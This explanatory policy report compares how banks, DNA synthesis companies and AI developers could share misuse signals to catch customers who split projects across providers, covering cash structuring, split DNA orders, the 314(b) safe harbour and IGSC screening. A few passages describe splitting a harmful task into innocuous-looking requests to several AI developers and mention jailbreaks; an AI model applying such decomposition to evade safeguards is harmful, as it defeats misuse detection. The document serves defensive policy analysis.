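# Sharing suspicious-activity signals between institutions to catch requests split across providers

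## How splitting across providers hides a pattern, and what providers could share

Banks, DNA synthesis companies and AI developers all watch their customers for signs of misuse. A provider, meaning the firm that serves the customer directly, can miss misuse when a customer splits one project across several providers so that none sees enough of it to object. Signal sharing means passing signs of misuse between firms so that somebody can connect them. A signal can be any information that suggests misuse, from a description of a new trick to a customer's account history.

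Suppose a customer in the United States deposits $4,000 in cash at each of three banks on the same day. A US bank must report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 to the government, according to eCFR's *§ 1010.311 Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency*, part of a continuously updated online version of the federal regulations. Each deposit is below that threshold, although together they total $12,000. The threshold dates from 1972, and the Treasury had never adjusted it for inflation, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit for Congress. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reported in September that the Treasury was considering higher thresholds. A higher threshold would change the amounts in this example, but customers could still stay below it by splitting deposits across banks.

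Each of the three banks has a record of one deposit well under the reporting threshold, so none of them has to file a report. Together, the three records show that the same person deposited $12,000 in a day.

If the customer had gone to three branches of one bank, that bank would have had to report. eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* treats all of a bank's domestic branches as one institution and requires the bank to add up a person's cash deposits over a business day if it knows they are related. The rule does not cover deposits at other banks.

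eCFR's *§ 1010.314 Structured transactions* bans anyone from arranging cash transactions, at one or more institutions, to avoid the report. The offence is called "structuring", and the definition that the reference site QuickCen reproduces covers deposits of any amount, on one day or several, by one person or by people acting together. Regulators therefore foresaw and banned splitting deposits across three banks to avoid the report, but the reporting rules alone put no bank in a position to notice it. Someone who runs three market stalls and banks each stall's takings separately might deposit the same sums with no intent to avoid the report. The combined view gives a bank a reason to ask a question, but it doesn't prove structuring.

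DNA synthesis has the same weakness. Laboratories order custom DNA online, and many providers check each order against databases of dangerous organisms before shipping it. A segment of a pathogen's DNA is generally harmless by itself, as the Engineering Biology Research Consortium explains in *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), though a skilled person may be able to use it to help rebuild a virus. The advocacy group ARI, in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026), defines a split order as parts of a pathogen that a customer orders separately from different providers as a disguise. Each provider then receives an order for a fragment, which its software may or may not flag, from a customer with a plausible story. Only someone with all the orders could see that the fragments come from one organism and make up much of it.

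On 5 November 2026 the US government issued a policy requiring federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers, who must verify their customers and screen their orders. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but pointed out that someone could still divide an order among several suppliers, according to a Chinese news report, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026).

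When a DNA company turns down an order, the customer can take the whole order to another company, which may screen less strictly or not at all. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium gives this as a reason for companies to share information. Better screening at the second company would probably catch such an order, because that company receives all of it. Better screening helps much less when a customer splits an order across companies, because a single piece may contain nothing for the software to find.

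Researchers have shown that a person can divide a harmful task into requests to AI models that each look harmless on their own. If the person splits the requests among three developers, each developer receives a question much like those that students and engineers send every day, and its model answers. None of the developers sees the whole task, which they would have refused.

The three industries differ in how hard it is to recognise the whole once somebody has the pieces. With cash, they can add up the transactions and compare the total with a threshold set by law. DNA fragments take more work, but a computer can check them against the genome of a known pathogen. AI developers have no equivalent reference for chatbot conversations. A person or another model has to judge whether several questions that seem reasonable separately are part of a harmful project, and many legitimate projects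 would look similar from the outside. Combining the pieces is therefore only part of the job for an AI developer, and maybe the easier part.

### Four levels of sharing

What a provider could pass on ranges from general advice to a customer's complete history. It helps to separate four levels, from the least revealing to the most:

- **Techniques** are descriptions of how people misuse a service, with no particular customer attached.
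- **Technical indicators** are traces that someone's activity leaves behind, such as a network address, which another provider can look up in its own logs.
- **Customer identities** say who the customer is.
- **Records of activity** say what the customer did.

| Level | Banking | DNA synthesis | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques | A fraud pattern: a new payee, then a large transfer | A way of disguising a dangerous sequence from screening software | A jailbreak, meaning an input that gets a model past its safeguards |
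| Technical indicators | The identification number of a device used to log in | The IP address behind a refused order | An IP address common to a group of abusive accounts |
| Customer identities | The name of an account holder | The name and laboratory of a customer whom a company turned away | The person or organisation behind a banned account |
| Records of activity | The date and amount of each deposit | The sequences that a customer ordered | The customer's prompts and the model's answers |

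US banks are already allowed to exchange signals at all four levels. In guidance from June 2026, the U.S. Department of the Treasury gave examples including IP addresses, video footage and the payee pattern in the table. *“Fraud” and the 314(b) Safe Harbor*, a summary of the guidance by the trade group America's Credit Unions, adds device numbers and transaction information. It also quotes the guidance's statement that banking secrecy law sets no limit on personal data within the programme.

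AI developers have published a shorter list. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is the non-profit through which six large US developers share safety and security information. The examples in its *FMF Information Sharing* include jailbreaks, "cyber-threat indicators" and "potential threat actors". The last term could mean a named customer or only a description of a hacking group. The list does not mention records of what individual customers asked.

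Techniques are the easiest signals to share. Once one developer passes on a jailbreak, every other developer can test its own model against it and strengthen its safeguards without knowing who wrote it. But because a technique doesn't identify who used it, sharing it can't connect the parts of a split project. If all three banks in the example are warned that people have been spreading cash across banks, each will look harder at its deposits, but each will still have a single $4,000 deposit that resembles thousands of others, and nothing in the warning will connect it to the other two.

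An indicator points to someone indirectly. If the depositor opened all three accounts from the same phone and one bank circulates the device number, the other two can search for it and find the matching accounts. The search finds nothing if the depositor used a different device each time. The value of sharing at this level therefore depends on how often people reuse devices or other identifiers, which is an empirical question. Indicators can also link strangers, since everyone in a university building may share one public IP address.

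Three banks that compare names and dates of birth will find a customer they share, no matter how many phones the customer uses. But banks have millions of innocent customers in common, and to see the $12,000 they need to compare amounts as well. The match is also only as reliable as the identity checks behind it. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium points out that many researchers may order DNA through one laboratory's account, and that distributors sometimes buy for clients they would rather not name. An AI account may require little more than an email address and a payment card.

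Records of activity can link the pieces of a split request, but how much they reveal without a name attached varies by industry. One $4,000 deposit looks like any other, so anonymous cash records are nearly useless for this purpose. DNA orders can be linked by their content. If two orders cover neighbouring stretches of the same pathogen's genome, they are worth investigating regardless of who placed them. A bill introduced in the US Senate in January 2026 would require companies to be able to submit information about orders for potentially dangerous sequences, in a form that protects privacy, to a common mechanism for detecting split orders. Prompts to an AI model probably fall somewhere between cash and DNA. Two prompts may plainly concern the same unusual subject, or they may be too generic to link.

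Records also help when comparing names fails. If three friends each deposit $4,000 on behalf of one of them, the banks have no shared name to match. A later transfer of all the money into one account would reveal the connection, but only to someone who can see the transfers.

### Sharing with other firms and reporting to government

Passing a signal to another provider is different from reporting it to the authorities, though people often confuse the two. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes them by direction, timing, and whether they are voluntary. Sharing is continuous and goes in several directions, and firms generally do it by choice, before any particular incident. A report goes only from the firm to an authority, after an event that meets set criteria, and usually because the law requires it.

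US banks report to the government and can also warn each other. They report cash transactions above $10,000 and, like other US financial institutions, file a confidential suspicious activity report (SAR) when they suspect a crime. Both reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. To warn each other about a customer, banks can rely on section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which lets registered institutions share suspicions without incurring liability. The two channels overlap when banks consider filing a SAR together. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* explains that they may discuss the case for this purpose, but may not share a SAR or reveal that one exists. In DNA synthesis, the separation between reporting and sharing is less formal. A company that still has doubts after questioning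 a customer can consult the weapons of mass destruction coordinator at the nearest FBI field office, but telling its competitors is a separate decision.

Banks still need to share information when they all report to one agency, because the agency can combine only what gets reported. Three deposits of $4,000, one at each of three banks, trigger no cash reports, and a bank will file a SAR only if an employee happens to notice something odd. If no bank files, FinCEN has nothing to combine. Even if one does, its report goes to the government and the other two banks learn nothing from it.

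In a brief on AI, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) observes that near misses and early warning signs often fall short of the criteria for a formal report, and it considers voluntary sharing the better channel for them. The pieces of a split project, if anyone notices them, are likely to be signals of this kind. The FMF also cautions against sharing forums that trigger reporting duties, because firms would respond by sharing less. It represents the companies that would bear those duties, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the incentive it describes is plausible.

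Some designs combine reporting and sharing. Under the Senate bill, either the Secretary of Commerce or an independent organisation chosen by the Secretary could run the mechanism for spotting split orders. The law would require DNA companies to send information to an outside body, as in reporting, so that their orders could be compared with one another's, as in sharing.

### Where opinions divide

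Few people object to developers warning each other about jailbreaks. People disagree about the more revealing levels of sharing, where signals can link one customer's requests at different companies.

Some people want Congress to give AI developers a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects a firm from liability if it shares information under stated conditions. They expect company lawyers to block any useful exchange without one. Even banks, which have such a rule, want more certainty. American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* reports that the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group, responded to the June 2026 guidance by pressing Congress and other agencies for "clear safe harbor protection". Others think an industry can organise sharing itself, and cite the FMF and the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose member companies follow a common protocol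 for screening DNA orders and customers. Opponents don't want competitors to pool signals about customers at all, because they think it would certainly harm privacy and competition, and they doubt it would improve safety.

They disagree on four questions. Does pooled detection, which looks for suspicious patterns in signals from more than one provider, catch more than each provider would catch alone? Does antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, forbid AI developers from doing it? Can providers compare customer data without exposing it? And will companies competing for the same customers trust each other enough to share what they know and act on what they receive?

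## The case for a legal safe harbour, and how US banks share suspicions

Supporters of a safe harbour for AI developers argue that a firm takes a legal risk when it names a customer it suspects. Suppose a developer bans a customer whom it suspects of writing malware and considers warning a competitor. If the suspicion is wrong, the customer may sue for breach of privacy or damage to their reputation, while most of the benefit of a correct warning goes to the competitor and the malware's intended victims. The developer's lawyers would probably advise against taking that risk largely for other people's sake. Supporters therefore expect developers to keep sharing information about jailbreaks and other techniques, but to pass on suspicions about particular customers only if a statute protects developers who do so.

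The best evidence for this comes from US banks. They compete for customers and keep those customers' data confidential, yet more than 7,200 financial institutions had registered to exchange suspicions about named people in fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2025*. Congress created the programme in October 2001 through section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, its response to the September 11 attacks. The detailed rules followed in September 2002, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Regulations to encourage cooperation*. An institution that follows the rules is not liable under any federal or state law for sharing, or for failing to tell the customer about it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 created similar protection for sharing signs of hacking, but section 314(b) is the closer parallel because it lets banks exchange customer identities and full records of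 activity.

### An exchange, step by step

Suppose the customer in the earlier example, who deposits $4,000 in cash at each of three banks, asks a teller at the first bank how large a deposit has to be before the bank reports it to the government. The teller mentions this to the compliance staff, who suspect money laundering and want to know whether the customer has been to other banks.

A US bank can use the safe harbour only if it has registered with FinCEN. Under the regulation in eCFR's *Voluntary information sharing among financial institutions*, registration is open to financial institutions that must run an anti-money-laundering programme. FinCEN's *Section 314(b) Fact Sheet* (2020) includes banks, casinos, insurers, securities brokers, and dealers in precious metals in its list. AI developers and DNA synthesis companies don't qualify. Registration lasts a year, after which the bank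 must send FinCEN a new notice.

Before sharing anything, the first bank must take reasonable steps to verify that the other bank has also registered. It can check a list that FinCEN makes available to participants, or ask the other bank. A bank that fails to register, fails to verify the recipient's registration, or breaks the rules on using and securing the information loses the safe harbour to that extent.

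The regulation also requires the bank to suspect that the activity it shares information about "may involve possible terrorist activity or money laundering". Under FinCEN's 2020 fact sheet, a bank needed only a reasonable basis to believe that the activity might involve one of those crimes. It didn't have to reach a firm conclusion or identify any criminal proceeds. Attempted transactions counted, and so did attempts to recruit "money mules", people who move criminal money through their own accounts.

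This bar is low, but it still limits what section 314(b) can do about splitting across providers. If the customer had kept quiet at the counter, none of the three banks would have had reason to suspect anything, and none could have relied on the safe harbour to ask the others about the deposits. As the regulation is worded, the banks also couldn't put every deposit under $10,000 into a shared database and search for people who appear more than once, because nearly all of those deposits would come from customers nobody suspects. The programme works when a customer splits a project carelessly and leaves at least one piece that looks odd. A safe harbour for AI developers with the same bar would have the same gap, which would probably matter more because someone who splits a request well sends each developer an ordinary question.

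Once the first bank becomes suspicious, it still has to decide which other banks to contact. A wire transfer record identifies the bank at the other end, but a cash deposit doesn't identify one, so the compliance staff might try every large bank with a branch nearby.

They can pass on almost anything they know, including the customer's name, the amount, and what the customer asked the teller. The other two banks can search their own records and reply with the deposits they find. Somebody can then see the $12,000. But the programme is voluntary, so the other banks don't have to reply.

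The main exception is the secrecy of SARs, which also stops a bank from saying that it has *not* filed one. If banks could say so whenever it was true, a refusal to answer would reveal that a SAR existed. FinCEN's *Cross-Border Information Sharing by Financial Institutions and SAR Confidentiality* (September 2025) explains the limits of this secrecy. Banks may share the underlying facts, such as deposit slips, cash records and alerts from their monitoring systems, even if an experienced colleague could guess from them that a SAR exists. One of FinCEN's examples is a cash log showing a clear pattern of structured deposits, which is almost exactly the record in this case. FinCEN is more cautious about internal analysis that gives an opinion on whether the activity is suspicious, since that may reveal a decision about a SAR. The first bank can therefore describe the deposit and the question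 at the counter, but it can't say that it has reported the customer.

Under the regulation, recipients may use the information only to identify and report money laundering or terrorist activity, to decide whether to open or keep an account or carry out a transaction, and to comply with anti-money-laundering rules. They may not use it to win the customer's business or to set the price of a loan. They must keep it secure, and the procedures banks already have for protecting customer data under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act are enough. Because banks can use the information in decisions about accounts, a customer may lose an account at one bank over another bank's suspicion and never learn why.

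A tip can also create a duty to report. If shared information leads a bank to suspect money laundering, it must file a SAR under the usual rules, and in urgent cases it must also telephone the authorities. The duty to file begins when suspicious transactions at a bank add up to $5,000, so the three deposits alone would not oblige any of these banks to file, though each could choose to. The Frontier Model Forum expects this kind of link between sharing and reporting to put firms off. It hasn't kept banks out of the programme, but they had reporting duties before section 314(b), so an extra report changes little for them. AI developers might react differently to a sharing scheme that brought new duties.

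If the three banks agree that the deposits are connected, they can file one joint SAR covering the full $12,000, which is more useful to an investigator than three separate reports of $4,000 each. They can still discuss the joint report with each other after filing it.

Banks can also share through an association, which may register and share in its own right if all its members are eligible financial institutions. In 2020 FinCEN made associations easier to set up. The organisation that runs one need not be a financial institution, and the members can create it by signing a contract with each other. Kenneth Blanco, then FinCEN's director, told bankers that companies selling compliance services could run associations. An association can operate a shared system for all its members, somewhat as Singapore's central bank does with its COSMIC platform. Only about 15 associations had registered in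 fiscal 2025, but this may still be the part of the programme most relevant to AI, because the Frontier Model Forum already has a similar structure, with a separate non-profit serving a few competing members.

### The fact sheet of June 2026

Evidence of fraud, too, is often split between banks. A victim sends money from one bank to a scammer's account at a second, and only the second bank can see the money leave again. Consumers reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, according to Federal Trade Commission figures cited by American Banker. Yet financial institutions had long hesitated to share information about fraud because they worried about confidentiality and about what the Section 314(b) programme covered, according to the law firm McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b) information sharing includes fraud* (2026). The section mentions only money laundering and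 terrorism.

FinCEN responded on 12 June 2026 with a new fact sheet, which replaced the one from 2020. Its legal reasoning has three steps, as Clyde & Co's *FinCEN Issues New Guidance on Section 314(b) Information Sharing* (2026) sets out:

1. Section 314(b) covers suspected money laundering.
2. Money laundering includes knowingly carrying out a transaction with the proceeds of certain crimes, which the law calls "specified unlawful activities".
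3. Those crimes include many kinds of fraud, such as bank fraud and wire fraud.

FinCEN concludes that a bank that suspects fraud may share what it knows under the safe harbour without first identifying proceeds being laundered.

The 2020 fact sheet already noted that fraud was on the list of crimes and said banks could share video footage and IP addresses. The new version states the conclusion about fraud outright and gives more examples. Besides device numbers, Sidley's *Beyond AML*, an analysis by another law firm, lists geographic locations, alerts from monitoring systems, and a bank's decisions to open or close an account.

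FinCEN also confirmed that banks may share in real time, including through electronic platforms. Sidley points out that stolen money may pass through several accounts before one bank finishes its internal review, so a warning that arrives the next day can be worthless. Speed matters less for the three cash deposits, because the banks could still report the customer a week later. AI misuse probably includes both kinds of case. Somebody attacking a computer network with a model's help may finish within hours, but a weapons project could take months.

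OCC's *Notification* (2026) also explains that a registered bank may share information with another even if it has no reason to think the recipient has any dealings with the person. The OCC (Office of the Comptroller of the Currency) supervises national banks. McDermott traces this to the regulation's permitted uses, which include deciding whether to open an account. A bank must therefore be able to receive information about people who are not yet its customers. In the example, the first bank can ask widely without knowing where else the customer went, and it can warn a fourth bank before the customer gets there. The drawback is that more banks will hold suspicions about people they have never dealt with, some of whom will be innocent.

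Participation is still voluntary, but bank regulators are encouraging it. On 9 July 2026 the OCC pointed its banks to the fact sheet, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, sent a similar letter. Sidley thinks examiners may now ask whether a bank's sharing policies are too narrow. McDermott is less sure and writes that it "remains to be seen" whether examiners will expect banks to use the programme against fraud.

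### Sharing with foreign banks

In its guidance of 5 September 2025, FinCEN encourages US institutions to share customer and transaction information with foreign ones, and explains that US banking secrecy law generally doesn't forbid it. But a footnote limits the guidance to sharing outside the section 314(b) safe harbour. A bank that follows the guidance therefore has no protection under that section if the customer sues, and it must work out for itself whether other federal laws, state laws or the foreign country's laws restrict the sharing.

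Himamauli Das, a former acting director of FinCEN, and Brent Wible objected to this in a December 2025 article. According to a summary by K2 Integrity, the advisory firm where Das works, they argue that Congress needs to legislate because, without a safe harbour, institutions that share across borders could still be held liable under other federal and state laws. They suggest that FinCEN and the banks look for interim measures and technical solutions.

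The June 2026 fact sheet helped only a little. The safe harbour can cover a foreign recipient if US law requires that institution to run an anti-money-laundering programme and it has registered, as all participants must. Many foreign banks, including some subsidiaries of US banks, won't meet those conditions. A US bank may share what it has learned through section 314(b) with a foreign affiliate for the permitted purposes, but Clyde & Co warns that the safe harbour won't protect this sharing unless the affiliate qualifies.

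US banks' sharing with foreign banks could in principle test whether firms need a statute to share information. The law protects US banks when they send information to other US institutions, but not when they send the same kinds of information to foreign banks. If they shared freely without that protection, the case for a safe harbour would look much weaker. However, FinCEN's annual figures cover only the protected programme, so they don't include sharing with foreign banks. AI developers would face the same problem in sharing across borders, because they have customers and competitors outside the United States.

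### How much institutions use it

FinCEN counts the SARs that mention section 314(b) in their narrative, the part where the filer explains the suspicion. The table combines figures from FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2023*, *Year in Review for FY 2024* and the 2025 edition. The latest figures run to the end of September 2025, so they don't show any effects of the new fact sheet.

| | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
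|---|---|---|---|
| Registered institutions | 7,790 | over 6,100 | over 7,200 |
| Institutions mentioning 314(b) in SARs | 1,300 | 1,693 | over 1,690 |
| SARs mentioning 314(b) | over 26,400 | 48,223 | over 65,480 |
| All SARs | 4.6 million | 4.7 million | 4.8 million |
| Share of SARs mentioning 314(b) | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

The number of SARs mentioning the programme grew about two and a half times in two years, while the total number of SARs barely changed. The latest increase came from more mentions per institution. About 1,690 institutions mentioned the programme in both fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, but the average rose from roughly 28 SARs each to 39. A few large banks could account for much of this increase, since the ten biggest filers submitted about 45% of all SARs in fiscal 2024.

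The number of registered institutions fell by more than a fifth in fiscal 2024 and then partly recovered. FinCEN gives no reason in its reviews, but problems with registration may have contributed to the fall. In May 2024 FinCEN moved the programme to a new website, according to a notice on FinCEN's *Section 314(a)*, the page for a related programme. The following month several bankers described trouble with registration in an online forum thread, *Fincen's new 314(a) / 314(b) portal*, which includes posts by ahkcompliance and tgray0812 (2024). One wrote that FinCEN had told them to register again, and another that their registration would expire within days and the renewal button did nothing. Registrations lapse after a year, so a faulty renewal process could remove many institutions from the list without any of them deciding to leave. This explanation is a guess based on a few forum posts,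 but it is consistent with the recovery a year later and with the near doubling of mentions in the year of the fall, which would be hard to explain if institutions had lost interest.

Participation is also uneven across the industry. Money services businesses, such as money transmitters and currency exchangers, filed about a quarter of all SARs in fiscal 2025, but only about 380 had registered for the programme. The programme may not catch a customer who splits transactions between a bank and several money transmitters that haven't registered for it, even if the bank becomes suspicious.

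A mention in a SAR is reasonable evidence that somebody used the programme and thought it worth telling FinCEN. It doesn't establish that the shared information changed anything, because the bank might have filed the same SAR without it. It also doesn't establish that the customer had split a scheme across banks, because one bank may have asked another about a single odd payment. FinCEN's review links 5,957 FBI arrests in fiscal 2025 to SARs and cash reports in general, but doesn't give the number of those reports that came from sharing between institutions.

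The count also misses a good deal of sharing. FinCEN encourages filers to mention section 314(b) but doesn't require it, so part of the growth may come from banks mentioning more of the sharing they already did. Exchanges that clear a customer don't appear in the figures, although FinCEN lists avoiding unnecessary SARs among the programme's benefits. If the second bank in the example had replied that the customer runs three market stalls, the first might have dropped the matter. The count can also include the same conversation twice, if both banks file a SAR that mentions it.

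Whatever the true amount of sharing, these figures can't show that the safe harbour caused it, because banks also answer to regulators who punish weak controls. FinCEN alone imposed over $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal 2025. An AI developer may not have the same reasons to look into a suspicious customer. Banks' hesitation to share about fraud is better evidence for the safe harbour, because the same banks, under the same regulators, held back where they doubted that the law protected them. Much of that evidence comes from law firms and a banking lobby that wants more protection, so it deserves some caution. The figures for the next two years will be a better test, because sharing about fraud should rise noticeably after June 2026 if legal doubt was the real obstacle.

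### Whether the protection would hold up in court

Daniel Stipano, a lawyer at Davis Polk who spent more than 30 years at the OCC, doubts that banks should rely on the new fact sheet. He told American Banker that the statute's safe harbour covers money laundering and terrorist financing, but not fraud itself. No court has tested the safe harbour, so nobody knows whether judges would accept FinCEN's interpretation. He had made a similar point about FinCEN's 2025 guidance in Davis Polk's *Dan Stipano discusses FinCEN’s data-sharing initiative with MoneyLaundering.com*, warning that sharing anything beyond suspected laundering or terrorist financing was "potentially outside the scope". He also thinks the fact sheet is largely consistent with what FinCEN had already said. Even where the safe harbour applies, a customer can still sue, and the bank has to raise its defence in court.

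Das takes a more favourable view. He says the fact sheet "unambiguously states that fraud is covered" and gives legal reasoning for it, and he expects the list of data types to reassure banks that were unsure about newer technologies. He thinks banks now have fewer reasons to stay out, but he accepts that guidance isn't binding in the way a law or regulation is. The two lawyers therefore agree on the fact sheet's legal status and differ mainly over whether FinCEN's guidance is enough for a bank to act on.

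The weak point in FinCEN's reasoning is the step from fraud to laundering. Laundering involves the proceeds of a crime, and a scam that a bank stops before the victim pays has produced no proceeds. A judge who read the statute narrowly might hold that a warning about such a scam had nothing to do with money laundering. FinCEN's best answer is that the rules require only a suspicion that the activity *may* involve laundering. Almost anyone who steals money through banks has to move it afterwards, so the suspicion will usually be reasonable. That seems a fair reading of the text, but judges have been free to prefer their own since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes.

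The lack of court cases is harder to interpret. The safe harbour may be strong, since nobody has defeated it in 25 years. But customers rarely find out that a bank has shared their information, because the law excuses banks from telling them, so few would know to sue. A single customer who discovered an exchange during another lawsuit could prompt the first ruling.

American Banker adds that a later administration could rewrite the guidance, which is why the industry wants Congress to put fraud into the statute. Anyone drafting a safe harbour for AI developers would face the same difficulty. Congress named two kinds of crime in 2001, but by 2026 banks mostly wanted to share information about a third, fraud. If a statute for AI listed only today's worries, such as biological weapons and hacking, developers' lawyers could be unsure whether it covered a new kind of misuse. Protecting sharing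 about any suspected misuse would avoid this, but it would also let competitors exchange information about far more of their customers.

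## The case for industry self-organisation, and how DNA synthesis companies screen customers

Self-organisation is the view that providers can agree on common checks without first needing a special statute. Its main appeal is that companies can change rules they wrote themselves without waiting for Congress. An agreement between companies can also apply in many countries at once, whereas section 314(b) is mostly limited to the US. Much of what a provider does about a suspicious customer also carries little legal risk. A company that questions its own customers and turns some away is only deciding whom to sell to, and it doesn't have to name anyone to a competitor.

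DNA synthesis is the best example of an industry organising itself. In 2009 five competitors (Blue Heron Biotechnology, DNA2.0, GeneArt, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies) founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and agreed to a common Harmonized Screening Protocol. Together they made 80% of all synthesised genes, according to GEN, a biotechnology magazine. Each already had its own screening process, but Nick Yan of GenScript said in the founding announcement, *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, that real gains in biosecurity required the companies to harmonise their practices. The US government published its first screening guidance a year later.

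The consortium became a non-profit corporation in 2015, according to IGSC's *International Gene Synthesis Consortium Adds New Global Members To Advance Biosecurity Objectives*, and had 23 members by 2022. Twist Bioscience, a Californian manufacturer that made 634,000 genes in its 2023 financial year, later put the membership at more than 40. Members now include Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron, the successor to one of the founders, and Biolytic, a specialist in technology for making short strands of DNA. The 80% figure describes output in 2009, and new companies have entered the market since, so it is a poor guide to the IGSC's share today.

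### From order to delivery

The current version of the protocol, 3.0, dates from 2024. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compared the protocol's customer checks with US guidance, UK guidance and an international industrial standard, and found that the four largely agree.

When a scientist at a young biotechnology company wants to order a gene from an IGSC member for the first time, the member begins by collecting the scientist's name, organisation and contact details, verifying the scientist's identity, and running basic checks such as a search of sanctions lists. It does this for every customer, including those who want harmless DNA. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (Rose, Alexanian and colleagues, 2024) places the identity check at the opening of an account and a further check of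 shipping and payment details when an order comes in.

There is less agreement on how thorough these checks should be. Carter and colleagues ask whether a working email address is enough proof of identity, and whether a company should ever ship to a home. Each company decides this for itself. Eurofins Genomics' *Gene Synthesis Safety & Regulatory Compliance*, for example, rules out deliveries to P.O. boxes and requires a signature for every parcel.

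Next, the company runs the DNA sequence through screening software. The IGSC updates its database of regulated pathogens every year, according to *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* (Seltzer, Isenberg and colleagues, 2026), a paper from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. Members look for "sequences of concern" by comparing the complete sequence of each gene with this database and with public gene databanks, and by checking the proteins that the gene could produce. The protocol defines these sequences broadly as any that someone could misuse to cause significant harm, including those that no law controls. This leaves a lot to the judgement of each company, which may break the rules if it flags too little or lose customers if it flags too much.

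If part of the scientist's gene matches a regulated virus, the company asks follow-up questions rather than refusing outright, because people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests need such DNA. Under version 3.0, it should check a government-issued identity document, confirm that the scientist works for a genuine life sciences organisation, obtain a written description of the intended use, and resolve any need for an export licence. The scientist should appear to have the expertise for the planned work, and the plan should suit the sequence. Orders that contain large parts of a regulated pathogen's genome get extra scrutiny.

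The protocol is stricter than the 2024 US framework on identity documents, which the framework didn't mention. It is looser on biosafety officers, who oversee hazardous work at institutions. Both the US framework and the UK guidance recommended asking for details of the customer's biosafety officer, but the protocol doesn't mention this.

DNA companies told Carter and colleagues that when they ask customers about their plans, the customers often write only "research purposes". Even detailed answers can be hard to judge. At one workshop, a participant with a doctorate in biomedical engineering tried to assess an order containing sequences from several unrelated organisms and came away with new respect for the people who do this work. Companies also can't insist on official approval, because some highly reputable laboratories have no formal approval process. So two conscientious IGSC members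 could reach opposite decisions about the same start-up, and a refusal shared between companies may reflect one company's caution more than anything the customer did.

In some countries, scientists order DNA through a local reseller, which buys it from a manufacturer abroad and handles the delivery, so the manufacturer may never learn who will use it. Under the protocol, members should sell to resellers only if they "agree to identify the end-user" and show that the end user meets the usual requirements. Carter and colleagues note that this kind of check depends on resellers disclosing that they are resellers.

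If the answers satisfy the company, it makes and ships the gene, which takes about a week according to the Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025). If they don't, the company can refuse the order and inform the authorities. US guidance has long encouraged companies to report suspicious orders to the FBI, but Seltzer and colleagues point out that the guidance doesn't clearly define "suspicious", so companies use different definitions.

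In either case the company keeps a record. The IGSC's founders set the retention period at eight years. Guidance from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, recommended at least three years, or longer, such as eight, if that wasn't too burdensome. Long retention helps an investigator who finds a suspicious organism years later and wants to know who bought its DNA. It could also help someone reconstruct a split order, provided they could get the records of every company involved.

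### What one member tells another

If the first company refuses the scientist's order and the scientist goes to a second IGSC member, does the second member hear about the refusal?

DNA synthesis companies apparently don't warn each other about suspicious activity, or at least the protocol doesn't require them to. According to the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, members commit to keeping records, refusing and reporting orders, complying with regulations, and screening customers and sequences. Carter and colleagues compare 27 customer-screening practices across the protocol and the three other documents, and warning another company is not one of the 27. Seltzer and colleagues write that consortia have helped companies develop standards and share best practices, but often have no system for sharing the information that would reveal a split order. An employee at the first company could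 telephone a counterpart at the second, but the call would rest on personal trust, and the caller would have no equivalent of the protection that section 314(b) gives banks.

IGSC members share a screening protocol and a pathogen database, but each company screens its own customers alone. They don't routinely exchange signals about those customers, whether technical indicators, identities or records of activity. The IGSC therefore doesn't prove that competitors can pool such signals without a statute.

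A common standard achieves some of what a warning would, because a second member that screens well should question the same order. But the second member doesn't know that the customer has already tried another member, and a customer who has been through one set of questions may have better answers the next time. Seltzer and colleagues call this "venue shopping" and say that monitoring at a single provider wouldn't detect it.

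A common standard helps against split orders mainly if it requires companies to screen short pieces of DNA. SecureDNA, a non-profit that offers free screening software, relies on this as its main defence, according to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026). Its software checks stretches so short that a piece small enough to escape detection is hard to build anything from. AI developers can't expect as much from better checks at each company, because they have no known genome to compare a question with.

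Sharing customer information was already an obstacle in 2010, when the U.S. Government issued its first guidance and rejected a suggestion for a central list of approved customers as impracticable. The list would have needed constant updating, and companies would have had to share their customer lists with each other. The government rejected the idea even though an approved list, unlike a list of refused customers, wouldn't harm the reputation of anyone on it.

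### Companies outside the agreement

The IGSC can't bind a company that hasn't joined. Its founders' 80% was a share of genes produced, but a person trying to avoid screening cares more about how many companies don't screen, however small they are. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation. By 2030 it wants more than 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA or DNA-making machines to screen both orders and customers. Since this is still a target, the industry has presumably not reached that level after 17 years of voluntary screening.

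Membership is also a weak guarantee of good screening. Before joining, a company must show that it can screen, but the Engineering Biology Research Consortium found in 2022 that the IGSC required no retesting afterwards. A member's screening could get worse without any competitor noticing.

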